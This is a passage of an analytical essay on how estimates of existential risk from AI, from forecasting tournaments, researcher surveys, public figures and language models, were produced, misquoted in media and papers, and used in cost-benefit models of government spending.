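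Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The clearest miss was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal level by 2025. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced that their systems had done so. A 2023 leak had already put the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at $63 million, above the superforecasters' median forecast of $35 million for the most expensive training run by 2024. *AI Forecasting* (2023) describes separate forecasts for two tests of AI, one in mathematics and one in general knowledge, in which a year's progress also far exceeded what most forecasters had expected.

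The olympiad result favours the experts, who had rated it 3.7 times as likely as the superforecasters had. This is only a modest success, because the experts also thought it would probably not happen. It is also a single question, and even if a forecaster's 2.3% estimates are well calibrated, about one in 43 of those events will occur.

*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares both groups' forecasts with two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends existing trends. Both rules performed well, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual performance, but the medians only weakly beat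 the no-change rule and did not beat the trend rule.

This makes the scores hard to use for judging extinction estimates. "Humanity will survive this year" is a no-change forecast, and it will be correct every year until extinction occurs. Someone who recognises that most things stay the same will score well on a set of questions where little changes, whether or not they can judge the rare cases of drastic change.

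The institute had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range estimates to trust. It found that people with good short-range scores were not noticeably more or less worried about extinction than people with bad ones, so the low figures can't be defended on the grounds that better forecasters gave them. Forecasting skill may still be relevant, because 38 questions measure it imprecisely and could have hidden a real connection. Other good forecasters don't settle the matter either. In the summer of 2022, the Metaculus community put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at roughly 30%, over three times the superforecasters' 9%.

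Waiting won't directly settle which estimate is more accurate. Even 78 years of survival, from 2022 to 2100, would be weaker evidence than the answer to one question about an olympiad. Suppose someone considers the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% equally likely to be the true risk of extinction through AI by 2100. Survival has a 99.62% chance if the first figure is right and a 97% chance if the second is, so after seeing it the person should put 50.7% on the lower figure and 49.3% on the higher.

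Forecasters could test small probabilities on other subjects. For example, superforecasters might give each of 100 unrelated events a 0.38% chance, while experts give each a 3% chance. The chance that none of the events happens is 68% if the superforecasters are right and 5% if the experts are. Such a test would show whether either group can tell a 1-in-30 event from a 1-in-260 event, but not whether that skill carries over to extinction, where there are no similar events to learn from.

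Astral Codex Ten argues that underestimating AI's progress is only weakly linked to underestimating its danger, since most participants already expected AGI by 2100 and disagreed about what would follow. Consistent with this, ESPAI's respondents brought their forecast of advanced AI forward by 13 years without changing their median for an extremely bad outcome. The adversarial collaboration suggests a stronger link, at least for its sceptics. If they place most of the danger after 2100, and AI develops much faster than they expected, some of that danger should move into this century.

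### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The XPT questioned its participants over a few months. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the institute's attempt to track opinion over three years through monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other specialists. The panel, known as LEAP, also includes about 60 superforecasters, and the institute puts the same questions to some 1,400 members of the public.

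The first report, in November 2025, introduced the error by presenting the panel's 23% for "rapid" progress as a probability, when it was a predicted share of panellists. The error is easy to make with questions of this type. Panellists were given the "rapid" scenario, in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks, and two slower ones. No measurement can decide which scenario has come closest, so the institute asked panellists to predict the panel's verdict.

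The predicted share of panellists who will choose "rapid" is different from the probability that progress will be rapid. A panellist who is sure that progress will be moderate, but that 23% of colleagues will call it rapid, answers 23% and sees no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid". Another might see a 25% chance of a breakthrough so obvious that 80% of the panel would choose "rapid", and otherwise expect only 4% to do so. That panellist also answers 23%, since 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 4% = 23%. Readers can't use the published average to distinguish between these views, and the chance of rapid progress could be well above or well below that average.

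titotal wrote a full explanation of the error after talking to the institute, and comments on *Introducing LEAP* record that the institute corrected both the report and the accompanying post within days of publication. Copies and summaries made before the correction don't change with it, so a writer who finds the 23% should check how the question is worded there.

The institute's February 2026 post on the fifth wave discussed when AI would overtake superforecasters on its own forecasting test. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), the post left out qualifications that were in the full report. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but readers can check its claim by comparing the post with the report.

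The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the eighth wave, the first to repeat a question from the first wave, about AI's effect on society by 2040. The main advantage of the design is that it can repeat questions to the same panel, whereas changes in ESPAI's figures between waves could come partly from a different set of respondents.

In the ninth wave, which ran in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the AI catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity and about lesser disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The public gave 35% and superforecasters gave 70%, so superforecasters' estimates of harm from AI are not always lower than experts'. For the larger catastrophe, the median expert attributed about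 two-thirds of the total risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

The XPT defined an AI catastrophe by almost the same threshold as LEAP, so their estimates can be roughly compared. In 2022 the XPT's AI experts put the chance by 2100 at 12%, without assuming anything about the pace of progress. LEAP's experts gave a lower figure, 10%, even for rapid progress. AI had progressed faster in the four years between than forecasters had expected, which might have been expected to raise the estimate. The figure was most likely lower because the institute asked different experts.

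## Headlines, lists and chatbots, 2022 to 2026

Most people never open a survey report and instead see its figures in a talk, a news story or, more recently, a chatbot's answer. The claim that half of AI researchers give at least a 10% chance of human extinction has been repeated especially widely. It comes from the 2022 wave of ESPAI and resembles several of that survey's results but matches none of them.

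### "Half of AI researchers"

The original numbers are in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The organisers contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two machine-learning conferences and received 738 responses (17%), some of them partial. One question asked about the overall impact of high-level machine intelligence, assuming it will exist at some point. The median probability given for an "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" outcome was 5% and the mean was 14%. A quarter of respondents gave it no chance, and 48% (about 350 people, if all 738 answered the question) gave it at least 10%.

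The general question about extinction or disempowerment had 149 answers, with a median of 5%, and the one about extinction or disempowerment from losing control of AI had 162, with a median of 10%.

Two of these three results could be the source of the famous sentence. The 48% is roughly half, and a median of 10% means that at least half of the 162 people gave 10% or more. The general question is closest to the sentence's wording but doesn't support it, because with a median of 5%, at most 74 of the 149 people can have given 10% or more. The exaggeration may be slight, since 47% of those asked that question in 2023 gave 10% or more.

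In AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Katja Grace summarised the two extinction questions under the label "Explicit P(doom)=5-10%", which dropped some of their wording from the start. The 5% and 10% are the medians of two groups who answered different questions, though together they look like a range of opinion.

The sentence spread in 2023. The physicist Max Tegmark wrote in *TIME* that, according to a recent survey, "half of AI researchers" give AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. Unlike the 48% result, his statement refers to AI researchers in general, not just those who answered the question. It also omits the assumption that high-level machine intelligence exists and the words "in the long run", and it mentions only extinction, which the survey gave as an example of an extremely bad outcome. If Tegmark meant the loss-of-control question, his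 statement omits disempowerment and the loss of control.

In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Sundin names Tegmark, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the campaigner Tristan Harris among those who repeated the claim, and points to a fact-check by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. AI Impacts itself counted ten pieces that had cited the survey by May 2023, five of them in *The New York Times*, including an essay by Harari and others.

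Sundin's title overcorrects. The survey had a 17% response rate, and the views of the other 83% are unknown, so it can't show that half of AI researchers *don't* believe in a 10% risk. It would be just as wrong to divide 350 by 4,271 and conclude that only 8% of researchers do. The survey does show that about half of the machine-learning researchers who answered it in 2022 gave at least a 10% chance that machines better than people at every task, if they ever exist, will have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction. In the 2023 wave, that share fell to 38%.

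Grace wrote in AI Impacts' 2025 list of answers to critics that misunderstandings of the survey had "proliferated", and partly blamed the terse 2022 post. She mainly worried that people underrate the survey's methods, but a terse post also makes the results easier to overstate.

### What later papers kept

Later papers omitted different parts of the finding. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that "roughly 40% of respondents" saw more than a 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes from AI progress". This wording mentions the respondents but omits the condition, and "catastrophic" could mean something far milder than extinction. The 40% seems to come from the 2023 wave, while the paper's date for AI exceeding human performance, 2061, matches the 2016 wave. Readers would reasonably assume both came from one survey.

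*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) is more accurate. It reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of "consequences as serious as human extinction", a phrase that can also cover disempowerment. But it doesn't explain that the percentages come from different questions, so readers could mistake the range for a margin of error.

*Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) has a table with four entries under the heading of risk assessments. One quotes the 2022 median accurately, apart from its condition, but attributes it to "738 AI experts". Another lists Toby Ord's estimates as chances of human extinction, although Ord estimated existential catastrophe, so the two sets of numbers are for different events. The other two entries, an open letter and a statement by Anthropic, give no probabilities.

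All of this is avoidable. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives the full question, the median, the mean and the number of answers in one sentence.

When the 2023 survey results appeared in January 2024, newspapers mostly reported the median. Scientific American describes the headlines as variations on the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Gizmodo wrote of a 5% chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". The 5% figure is the median for the general question, but the wording describes the event in the loss-of-control question, which had a median of 10%.

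In less than a year, the public heard that half of researchers see a risk of at least 10%, and then that researchers put it at 5%. Both statements can describe the same answers, though someone who missed the details might have concluded that the experts had become less worried. In the 2022 wave alone, answers to the overall-impact question could have supported the headlines "AI researchers see 5% risk", "Nearly half of AI researchers see 10% risk or more" or "One in four AI researchers sees no risk".

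### Lists of individual estimates

Other figures reach readers through lists of prominent people and their p(doom). *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists 12 people, citing Wikipedia and PauseAI. Their figures run from 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to 0% for the investor Marc Andreessen. Using the midpoint of each range, the median is 20% and the mean is 38%, both far above the corresponding figures from AI researchers. These people are on the list because they are well known and have given a number, not because they were sampled from any group, and people with extreme views may be more willing to give a number.

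The paper warns that many of the experts don't specify a period and that definitions of "doom" vary. The list itself gives only names and percentages, however, so readers can't tell which entries are comparable. The original statements behind five of them differ considerably:

| Person | Figure in the list | What the person had said |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | 46% | Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI; an AI takeover alone was about 20% |
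| Holden Karnofsky | 50% | Nobody should be confident that the odds of an AI takeover are below 10% or above 90%, if transformative AI comes soon |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic", allowing for a 50% chance that it reaches human level within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction within three decades |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | Things go "really, really badly", at the upper figure |

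Karnofsky's 50% looks like the midpoint of a range he gave to express uncertainty. Christiano's figure is conditional on somebody building powerful AI, while Bengio's already includes the chance that nobody builds it soon. To compare the last two, a reader would have to multiply Christiano's figure by the probability of powerful AI, which the list doesn't include.

Lists usually give Hinton's 10–20% without its period of three decades, which Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues (2025) include in *Does AI pose an existential risk?* *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) includes two figures for Hinton. It takes 50% from Wikipedia's list, along with Amodei's 10–25%, and presents both as chances of extinction through losing control of superintelligence. A footnote quotes a newspaper report of Hinton's 10–20%. According to the abstract, the paper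 draws on primary sources. Most of its quotations do come from them, but the probabilities do not.

In 2024 Hinton put his independent impression of the risk above 50%, but gave 10–20% as his view after taking everything into account, including what other people think. The lower figure is therefore a kind of pooled estimate, and an analyst who averages it with the estimates of Hinton's colleagues may count those colleagues twice. Using the higher figure avoids that problem, but Hinton doesn't consider it his best guess.

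Small differences between lists can also matter. *Why do Experts Disagree* gives Yampolskiy's estimate as 99% instead of 99.9%, which barely changes an average but raises the implied chance of human survival tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%.

### An error in a machine-written summary

Sundin suggests that writers could avoid false claims about the survey by having AI check their drafts. But AI can also introduce errors. *Expert Opinion*, a machine-written web page about views on AI risk, gives the XPT's medians for "AI extinction by 2100" as 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. Those are the medians for extinction from any cause; for extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

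The mistake doubles one group's estimate and multiplies the other's by 2.6. It is hard to notice because the page correctly gives the number of participants, the length of the discussions and the forecasts for the mathematical olympiad. The most obvious warning is an error message at the top of the page, from an unfinished template. Checking the arithmetic wouldn't help, since 6% is six times 1%. To find the mistake, a reader would have to look at the AI row in the tournament report.

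### September 2026

Until September 2026, these figures circulated mostly among people with some interest in the subject. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He wrote that "the people building AI" earnestly believe it could "kill us all by the end of the decade" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The post, which gave no probability, had more than 150 million views within two days.

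The probability came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers intend. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) quotes his reply, in which he agreed that AI could kill all humans and continued, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

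This statement is unusually clear for its kind because it specifies the event (the death of all humans), a period of ten years, and whose opinion it is. But "more than 10%" is only a lower limit, so it would fit a belief of 11% or 60%. GDN Online reports that Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" and worried about what the technology might become if it improved itself, but did not explain how people would die.

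Many reports were accurate. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* quoted the figure with its period, and The Next Web stressed that Hubinger was giving a personal estimate, that it was not a company forecast, and that many serious researchers put the risk far lower. Others changed something:

- CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) has no period in its headline or its summary.
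- Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, rounded "more than 10%" down to 10%. The summary adds "without proper safeguards", a condition that isn't in Hubinger's estimate.
- Briefly's *Shut It Down* (2026) called Hubinger a former employee, apparently confusing the person who had resigned with the one who had stayed.
- A second story from Fortune (2026) made Coxon's claim weaker, so that "some" people working on AI believed it could "threaten human life".
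- Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, treated one employee's forecast as a threat by the company.

The worst headline, *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026), combined the two posts. It joined Hubinger's probability to Coxon's deadline and attributed the result to Coxon, although neither of them had said it. Spread evenly, a 10% risk is about 1% a year over ten years, but about 2.6% a year over the four years or so to the end of 2030. Chen's list of key points, just below the headline, keeps the two statements apart and gives Hubinger's period correctly, but anyone who shares only the headline repeats the error.

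Counting news reports also overstates how much independent reporting there was. GDN Online, based in Bahrain, and Nairobi Law Monthly open with almost the same sentence because both carry the same BBC story.

### Whether the warnings were independent

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* soon listed Hubinger's figure with Hinton's 10–20%, Elon Musk's figure of up to 20% and Amodei's 25%, as views that influential people in AI had held for years. But Hubinger estimated the risk of extinction within ten years, Hinton's estimate covered thirty years, and Amodei's was for things going "really, really badly". If Hinton's risk were constant over the three decades, it would be between 3.5% and 7.2% in the first ten years, below Hubinger's figure.

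Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board. Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the near term. Axios quotes him as expecting people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without better alignment, in which case "most people could die". This is a serious warning, but it gives no number, depends on a condition, and concerns most people rather than everyone. The word "reaffirm" in the headline makes it sound like a second estimate of the same risk.

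Coxon's post and Hubinger's reply together contain only one personal estimate of the danger, Hubinger's, so they don't count as two sources. Coxon was reporting what the people who build AI believe. Hubinger is one of those people, and the reply is good evidence that Coxon described colleagues' beliefs correctly.

The wider group also shares a history. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, Goedecke traces the belief to the mid-2000s and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose papers have argued since at least 2008 that superintelligent AI could destroy all human life. Goedecke uses this history to show that the researchers are sincere, and it does make a sudden publicity campaign unlikely. It is also a reason not to treat their estimates as independent, since many of them learned the arguments from the same authors. In a footnote, Goedecke says the essay uses "AI researcher",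 "AI safetyist" and "rationalist" as near-synonyms. That works for describing one community, but it doesn't fit ESPAI's respondents, who are also AI researchers. Only about a tenth of them had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

Some people suspected marketing, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that Coxon left two months before any of his shares would have vested, which makes a financial motive hard to believe in his case. Hubinger still worked for the company, so a financial motive is harder to rule out for him, although admitting that his employer has no plan would be an odd way to promote it. Even a sincere estimate can be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

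It is also unclear what listeners should have understood by 10%. Axios notes that people inside an AI company may use the figure as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. It compares how the figure sounds to outsiders with Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance of disaster for the next generation of aircraft. Hubinger's figure is based on judgment, not on the kind of tests and flight records an aircraft engineer would use to estimate a failure rate.

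Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that others had already issued versions of Coxon's warning. The news was therefore mainly about who said it and how many people heard. The median p(doom) in the February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders was 25%, so someone who already knew those leaders' views had little reason to revise their own estimate.

The new figures reached the academic literature in about a month. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites Hubinger's estimate and one of about 50%, with no time period, from the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving. The paper also cites a conditional estimate of 70% within three years from Marcus Williams, taken from a cryptocurrency news site. Klainerman, a mathematician, considers predictions that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible and doubts that machines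 are close to improving themselves without human help. Although the paper cites the figures to dispute them, later authors can still cite it as a source for them.

### Asking the models

In November 2026 Julian Kauk of Friedrich Schiller University Jena asked chatbots, instead of people, ESPAI's general extinction question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers. Kauk used OpenRouter, a platform that sells access to many companies' models, and tested each model at every reasoning setting it offers, from none to maximum. Each answer had to include a probability, a 90% confidence range, the most likely cause from a list of four, and a short explanation. Kauk repeated everything five times. Of 3,330 requests, 3,220 produced a valid answer, and the experiment cost about $35.

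| | 241 language models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The models agreed with one another far more than the researchers did. This is partly because each model's figure is an average of five answers, which removes some random variation, while each researcher answered once. Kauk's reliability figures imply that single answers from the models would have a standard deviation of nearly 6 points, still only a quarter of the researchers'.

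Newer models' estimates were closer together than those of older models, but not clearly higher. Estimates varied more with price, rising for a typical model from 7.0% at $0.03 per million tokens of input (a token is a word or part of one) to 13.2% at $16. Longer reasoning hardly changed the estimates, though the upper end of the models' ranges was about 2.7 percentage points higher at maximum effort than at medium. At default settings, 88% of answers gave loss of control as the cause, and almost none gave malicious use.

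Kauk doubts that these are independent judgments. Kauk thinks they plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, which developers then shape when they train models to behave as intended. If so, chatbots may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among humans. Someone who asks three chatbots about the risk and gets "about 10%" each time could easily mistake this for agreement among three independent advisers.

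As evidence, Kauk reports that 18% of the explanations referred to surveys, polls, experts, researchers, scholars or forecasters. A program counted any explanation that contained one of those words. It would therefore count "experts disagree", even if the model hadn't taken a number from anyone, and miss a published figure repeated without its source. Kauk also didn't analyse the reasoning that some models produce before they answer. The true share of echoed answers could be much higher or lower than 18%.

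The models can't simply be repeating the result for the question Kauk used, since neither the researchers' median nor their mean was close to 10%. It is more plausible that they are repeating a number common in the wider literature. Ten percent is Ord's figure for AI, ESPAI's median for loss of control, the lower end of Hinton's range, and the threshold in the sentence about half of AI researchers. Hubinger's post probably had little influence on the models' estimates, as models from before September gave similar ones.

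### Other explanations for 10%

People who want to say "unlikely, but serious" often pick 5% or 10%, and models trained on human writing may have learned to do the same, whatever the danger. An experimenter could easily test this by asking the models for an answer in the form "1 in X", as the Forecasting Research Institute did with college graduates, and by asking about a danger for which nobody has published an estimate. If the models also give 10% for that danger, the figure has little to do with AI.

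Kauk's prompt may also have raised the models' estimates. Before asking for a probability, Kauk gave the models descriptions of four ways AI could cause a disaster, including bioterrorism and machines that seek power. ESPAI's question had no such list, so the models' answers may show something like unpacking bias. Kauk used one English prompt and acknowledges that other wordings or languages might give different results.

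Training could explain the narrow spread. Companies train chatbots to give measured answers on contested subjects, and both 0% and 70% would be awkward to defend. Newer models might agree more closely because developers use similar methods or because the models share more training text. If so, the 10% partly reflects decisions by 33 developers about how a chatbot should sound.

More expensive models gave higher estimates, and this may be because they are usually more capable and models have begun to understand what they can do. Kauk cites research in which models predicted, to some degree, which questions they would answer correctly. However, larger models also recall more of their training data, so the same pattern could come from better recall of published figures. Release dates also count against the self-knowledge explanation. Models became much more capable between 2023 and late 2026,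 but after Kauk adjusted for price and other differences, newer ones did not give clearly higher estimates. Kauk says only that self-knowledge would fit some of the results.

Models might also arrive at 10% independently, by evaluating the published arguments. If so, more reasoning time should presumably change some of their answers, but on average the answers barely changed. This suggests that the models are recalling a number, although their assessment of the arguments could have formed during training.

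Kauk proposes testing whether the estimates persist when developers withhold published figures from training. In the cleanest version, a developer would train two sets of otherwise identical models, one on ordinary text and the other on text with all the arguments but no numerical estimates of extinction risk. If the second set gave widely varying estimates or settled on a different number, the published figures would be the likely source of the 10%. If it still answered about 10%, copied numbers could not be the main reason, and habit, training for measured answers and the arguments themselves would remain possible explanations. Neither result would show whether 10% is correct.

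Such a test would be hard to run well, because the estimates appear in surveys, books, news stories, forum posts and lists, often in words such as "one in ten" or "half of AI researchers". A filter would also have to catch text written by other models, including pages like *Expert Opinion*. It would have to catch Kauk's own paper and data too, since they are freely available online and later models could learn from them.

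## Cost-benefit and economic models built on the estimates, 2020 to 2026

Economists and philosophers have used published extinction estimates to calculate how much governments should spend on preventing a catastrophe. The simplest calculation is

benefit = reduction in risk × number of people × value of a statistical life.

The value of a statistical life is the amount a government is willing to spend to prevent one expected death. American agencies estimate it from what people pay for products that make them slightly safer, such as smoke alarms, and from the extra wages workers demand for dangerous jobs. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

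The United States has about 330 million people. At $10 million each, and ignoring discounting, cutting the risk of extinction by a tenth would be worth these amounts to Americans alone:

| Risk of extinction | Reduction | Expected American deaths prevented | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 0.038 points | 125,400 | $1.3 trillion |
| 3% | 0.3 points | 990,000 | $9.9 trillion |
| 5% | 0.5 points | 1.65 million | $16.5 trillion |

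The first two risks are the XPT superforecasters' and AI experts' median estimates of extinction through AI by 2100, and the third is ESPAI's median. Because the benefit is proportional to the risk, the same programme is worth almost eight times as much under the AI experts' median as under the superforecasters'. The last row is the least reliable, because ESPAI's 5% also covers permanent disempowerment. If extinction makes up only a fifth of it, the benefit falls to $3.3 trillion. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a benefit that arrives in 50 years also loses more than three-quarters of its value.

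The one-tenth reduction in extinction risk is an assumption, and it affects the result as much as the probability of extinction does. Nobody can measure how much extinction risk a programme has removed, whereas road engineers can count crashes before and after they install a barrier.

### Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion programme

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use this method to argue that the US government should spend far more on preventing disasters, even if future generations count for nothing. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. These are the main published estimates they cite:

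| Danger | Estimate | Source | In their total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10%, existential catastrophe within a century | Ord's judgment | Yes |
| AI | Over 10%, existential catastrophe before 2070 | Joe Carlsmith's judgment | No |
| AI | 5%, extinction or disempowerment | ESPAI, 2022 | No |
| Engineered pandemic | 3%, existential catastrophe within a century | Ord's judgment | Yes |
| Engineered pandemic | 2%, extinction before 2100 | Oxford survey, 2008 | No |
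| Engineered pandemic | 7.6%, a tenth of humanity dies by 2100 | Two Metaculus forecasts multiplied together | No |
| Nuclear war | 5%, full-scale war within a century | Ord, in an interview | Yes |
| Nuclear war | 11%, thermonuclear war before 2070 | Metaculus | No |
| Nuclear war | 0.38% a year, US and Russia | Luisa Rodriguez's average of expert and superforecaster estimates | No |
| Nuclear war | 0.02% to 0.5% a year, US and Russia | Hellman's count of crises | No |

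The total therefore rests on one person's judgment, although the list makes it look like a summary of the literature. Assuming that the dangers are independent, Ord's three figures combine to

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) = 17% a century,

or 1.85% a decade at a constant rate. With fewer than nine billion people in the world, an average American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe. That makes the ten-year risk about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car crash.

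Shulman and Thornley treat Ord's figures for AI and pandemics as minimum estimates of the chance that five billion people die. This is reasonable for pandemics, but it is doubtful for AI because Ord's definition of existential catastrophe includes futures in which people survive under machines they can't control.

However, Shulman and Thornley do not use the 17% to calculate the benefit. They assume that their programme would lower the ten-year risk by 0.1 percentage points. The published estimates only make that assumption plausible, since 0.1 points is about a twentieth of 1.85%. This reduction would prevent about 180,000 expected American deaths. They value each at $7 million, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, and discount the total at 7% a year for ten years. This gives a benefit of $646 billion, compared with a cost of less than $400 billion. About 80% of the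 benefit goes to Americans already alive.

They chose those values to be cautious. The table also shows the values they consider more realistic, and the results if the programme removes the same share of a risk ten times smaller.

| Assumptions | Benefit | Benefit divided by cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious: 0.1 points, $7 million a life, 7% discount rate | $646 billion | 1.6 |
| Realistic: 0.5 points, $11.8 million a life, 3% discount rate | $8.05 trillion | 20 |
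| Cautious, a tenth of the risk | $65 billion | 0.2 |
| Realistic, a tenth of the risk | $805 billion | 2 |

With a tenfold error, the conclusion still holds for the realistic values but not for the cautious ones. Some readers may suspect an even larger error. The superforecasters' medians for extinction through AI, nuclear war and engineered pathogens add up to less than 0.5% by 2100, or about 0.06% a decade, so cutting the risk per decade by 0.1 percentage points would be impossible. That comparison is harsh because the medians cover only extinction, and a catastrophe can kill five billion people without killing everyone.

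The budget also doesn't match the risks. Shulman and Thornley's itemised costs total $320 billion, of which about 94% is for biological defences and $10 billion is for AI. Yet AI accounts for more than half of the 17% risk, while Ord's 3% for pandemics is only about 0.3% a decade. If biological defences are to provide most of the reduction, they must remove about a third of that 0.3% to achieve the cautious cut, and they can't achieve the realistic one. The $20 billion for AI and nuclear weapons would then have to be extraordinarily effective, unless pandemics that kill five billion people are much more likely than Ord estimates existential pandemics to be.

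The strongest argument for the biological spending appears in a footnote and doesn't rely on an extinction estimate. By one 2020 calculation, COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, so the annual risk is about 1%. Lowering it to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the biological measures cost. A critic can still doubt that the measures would prevent one in five such pandemics, but the 1% figure is based on history rather than a survey.

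### Jones on growth and the price of safety

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks when faster growth would justify a risk of extinction. He supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year but adds a constant annual risk δ of killing everyone. Using it for another year is worthwhile as long as

δ × *v* < 10%,

where *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so *v* is about 6. People should therefore refuse to use the AI at all if the annual risk is above 1.7%. If they do use it, *v* rises as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, and at some point they should stop.

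How soon they should stop depends on how much wellbeing wealth can add. With log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, so wellbeing can grow without limit. Economists often use utility functions with higher risk aversion, in which wellbeing has an upper limit no matter how much wealth grows. Jones gives results for risks of 1% and 2%, and the first row of this table follows from his equations.

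| Annual risk | Log utility | Bounded utility (risk aversion of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 940 years of use, 61% total risk | 27 years, 2.6% |
| 1% | 40 years, 33% | 4.5 years, 4% |
| 2% | Stop at once | Stop at once |

Jones says that the annual risk values of 1% and 2% "are completely made up". The calculation uses no expert estimates, and only the value of life comes from data. The decision is very sensitive to the risk near the threshold, since doubling it from 1% to 2% cuts the time people choose to use the AI from 40 years to zero. Below the threshold, log utility gives strange results. A tenfold fall in the annual risk makes people accept a higher total risk, because they go on using the AI for centuries.

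Jones finds that bounded utility favors caution, but that quite large risks can become acceptable if AI also cures diseases, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extends the model to include growth from sources other than AI. This weakens the case for taking high risks, since people who refuse AI still get richer.

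In a second paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that somebody will develop AI anyway. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per head of about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, that is roughly 5% of GDP a year. The full model also accounts for the greater hardship of each additional dollar spent and the limited effect of spending on the risk.

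Jones's baseline is a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Unlimited spending could lower that risk to 0.5%, and spending equal to one year's GDP would lower it to 0.75%. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

In Jones's model, only the value of life is based on measurement. Jones cites the medians of 5% and 10% from the survey by Grace and colleagues as a reason to take the danger seriously, then chooses 1% as a conservative benchmark. He also writes that many experts put the catastrophic risk over the next decade at 0.3% or more, about the death rate from COVID-19. The survey can't directly support the ten-year figure, because its extinction questions covered either 100 years or no fixed period.

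The recommended spending falls quickly as the risk gets smaller. Jones reports the first four results below, and solving his equation gives the last.

| Ten-year risk | Best annual spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% |
| 10% | About 40% |

The conclusion therefore doesn't hold if the risk is ten times lower. The XPT's AI experts put the risk at 3% by 2100. Spread evenly over 78 years, that is about 0.39% a decade, and the best level of spending in the model is about 5.5% of GDP. The superforecasters' 0.38% comes to only 0.05% a decade, and the best level is zero. But if the superforecasters expected the whole 0.38% to fall within the next ten years, the best level would be about 5% of GDP. Anyone who puts a published probability into this model has to know when the respondents expected the danger, which most surveys don't ask.

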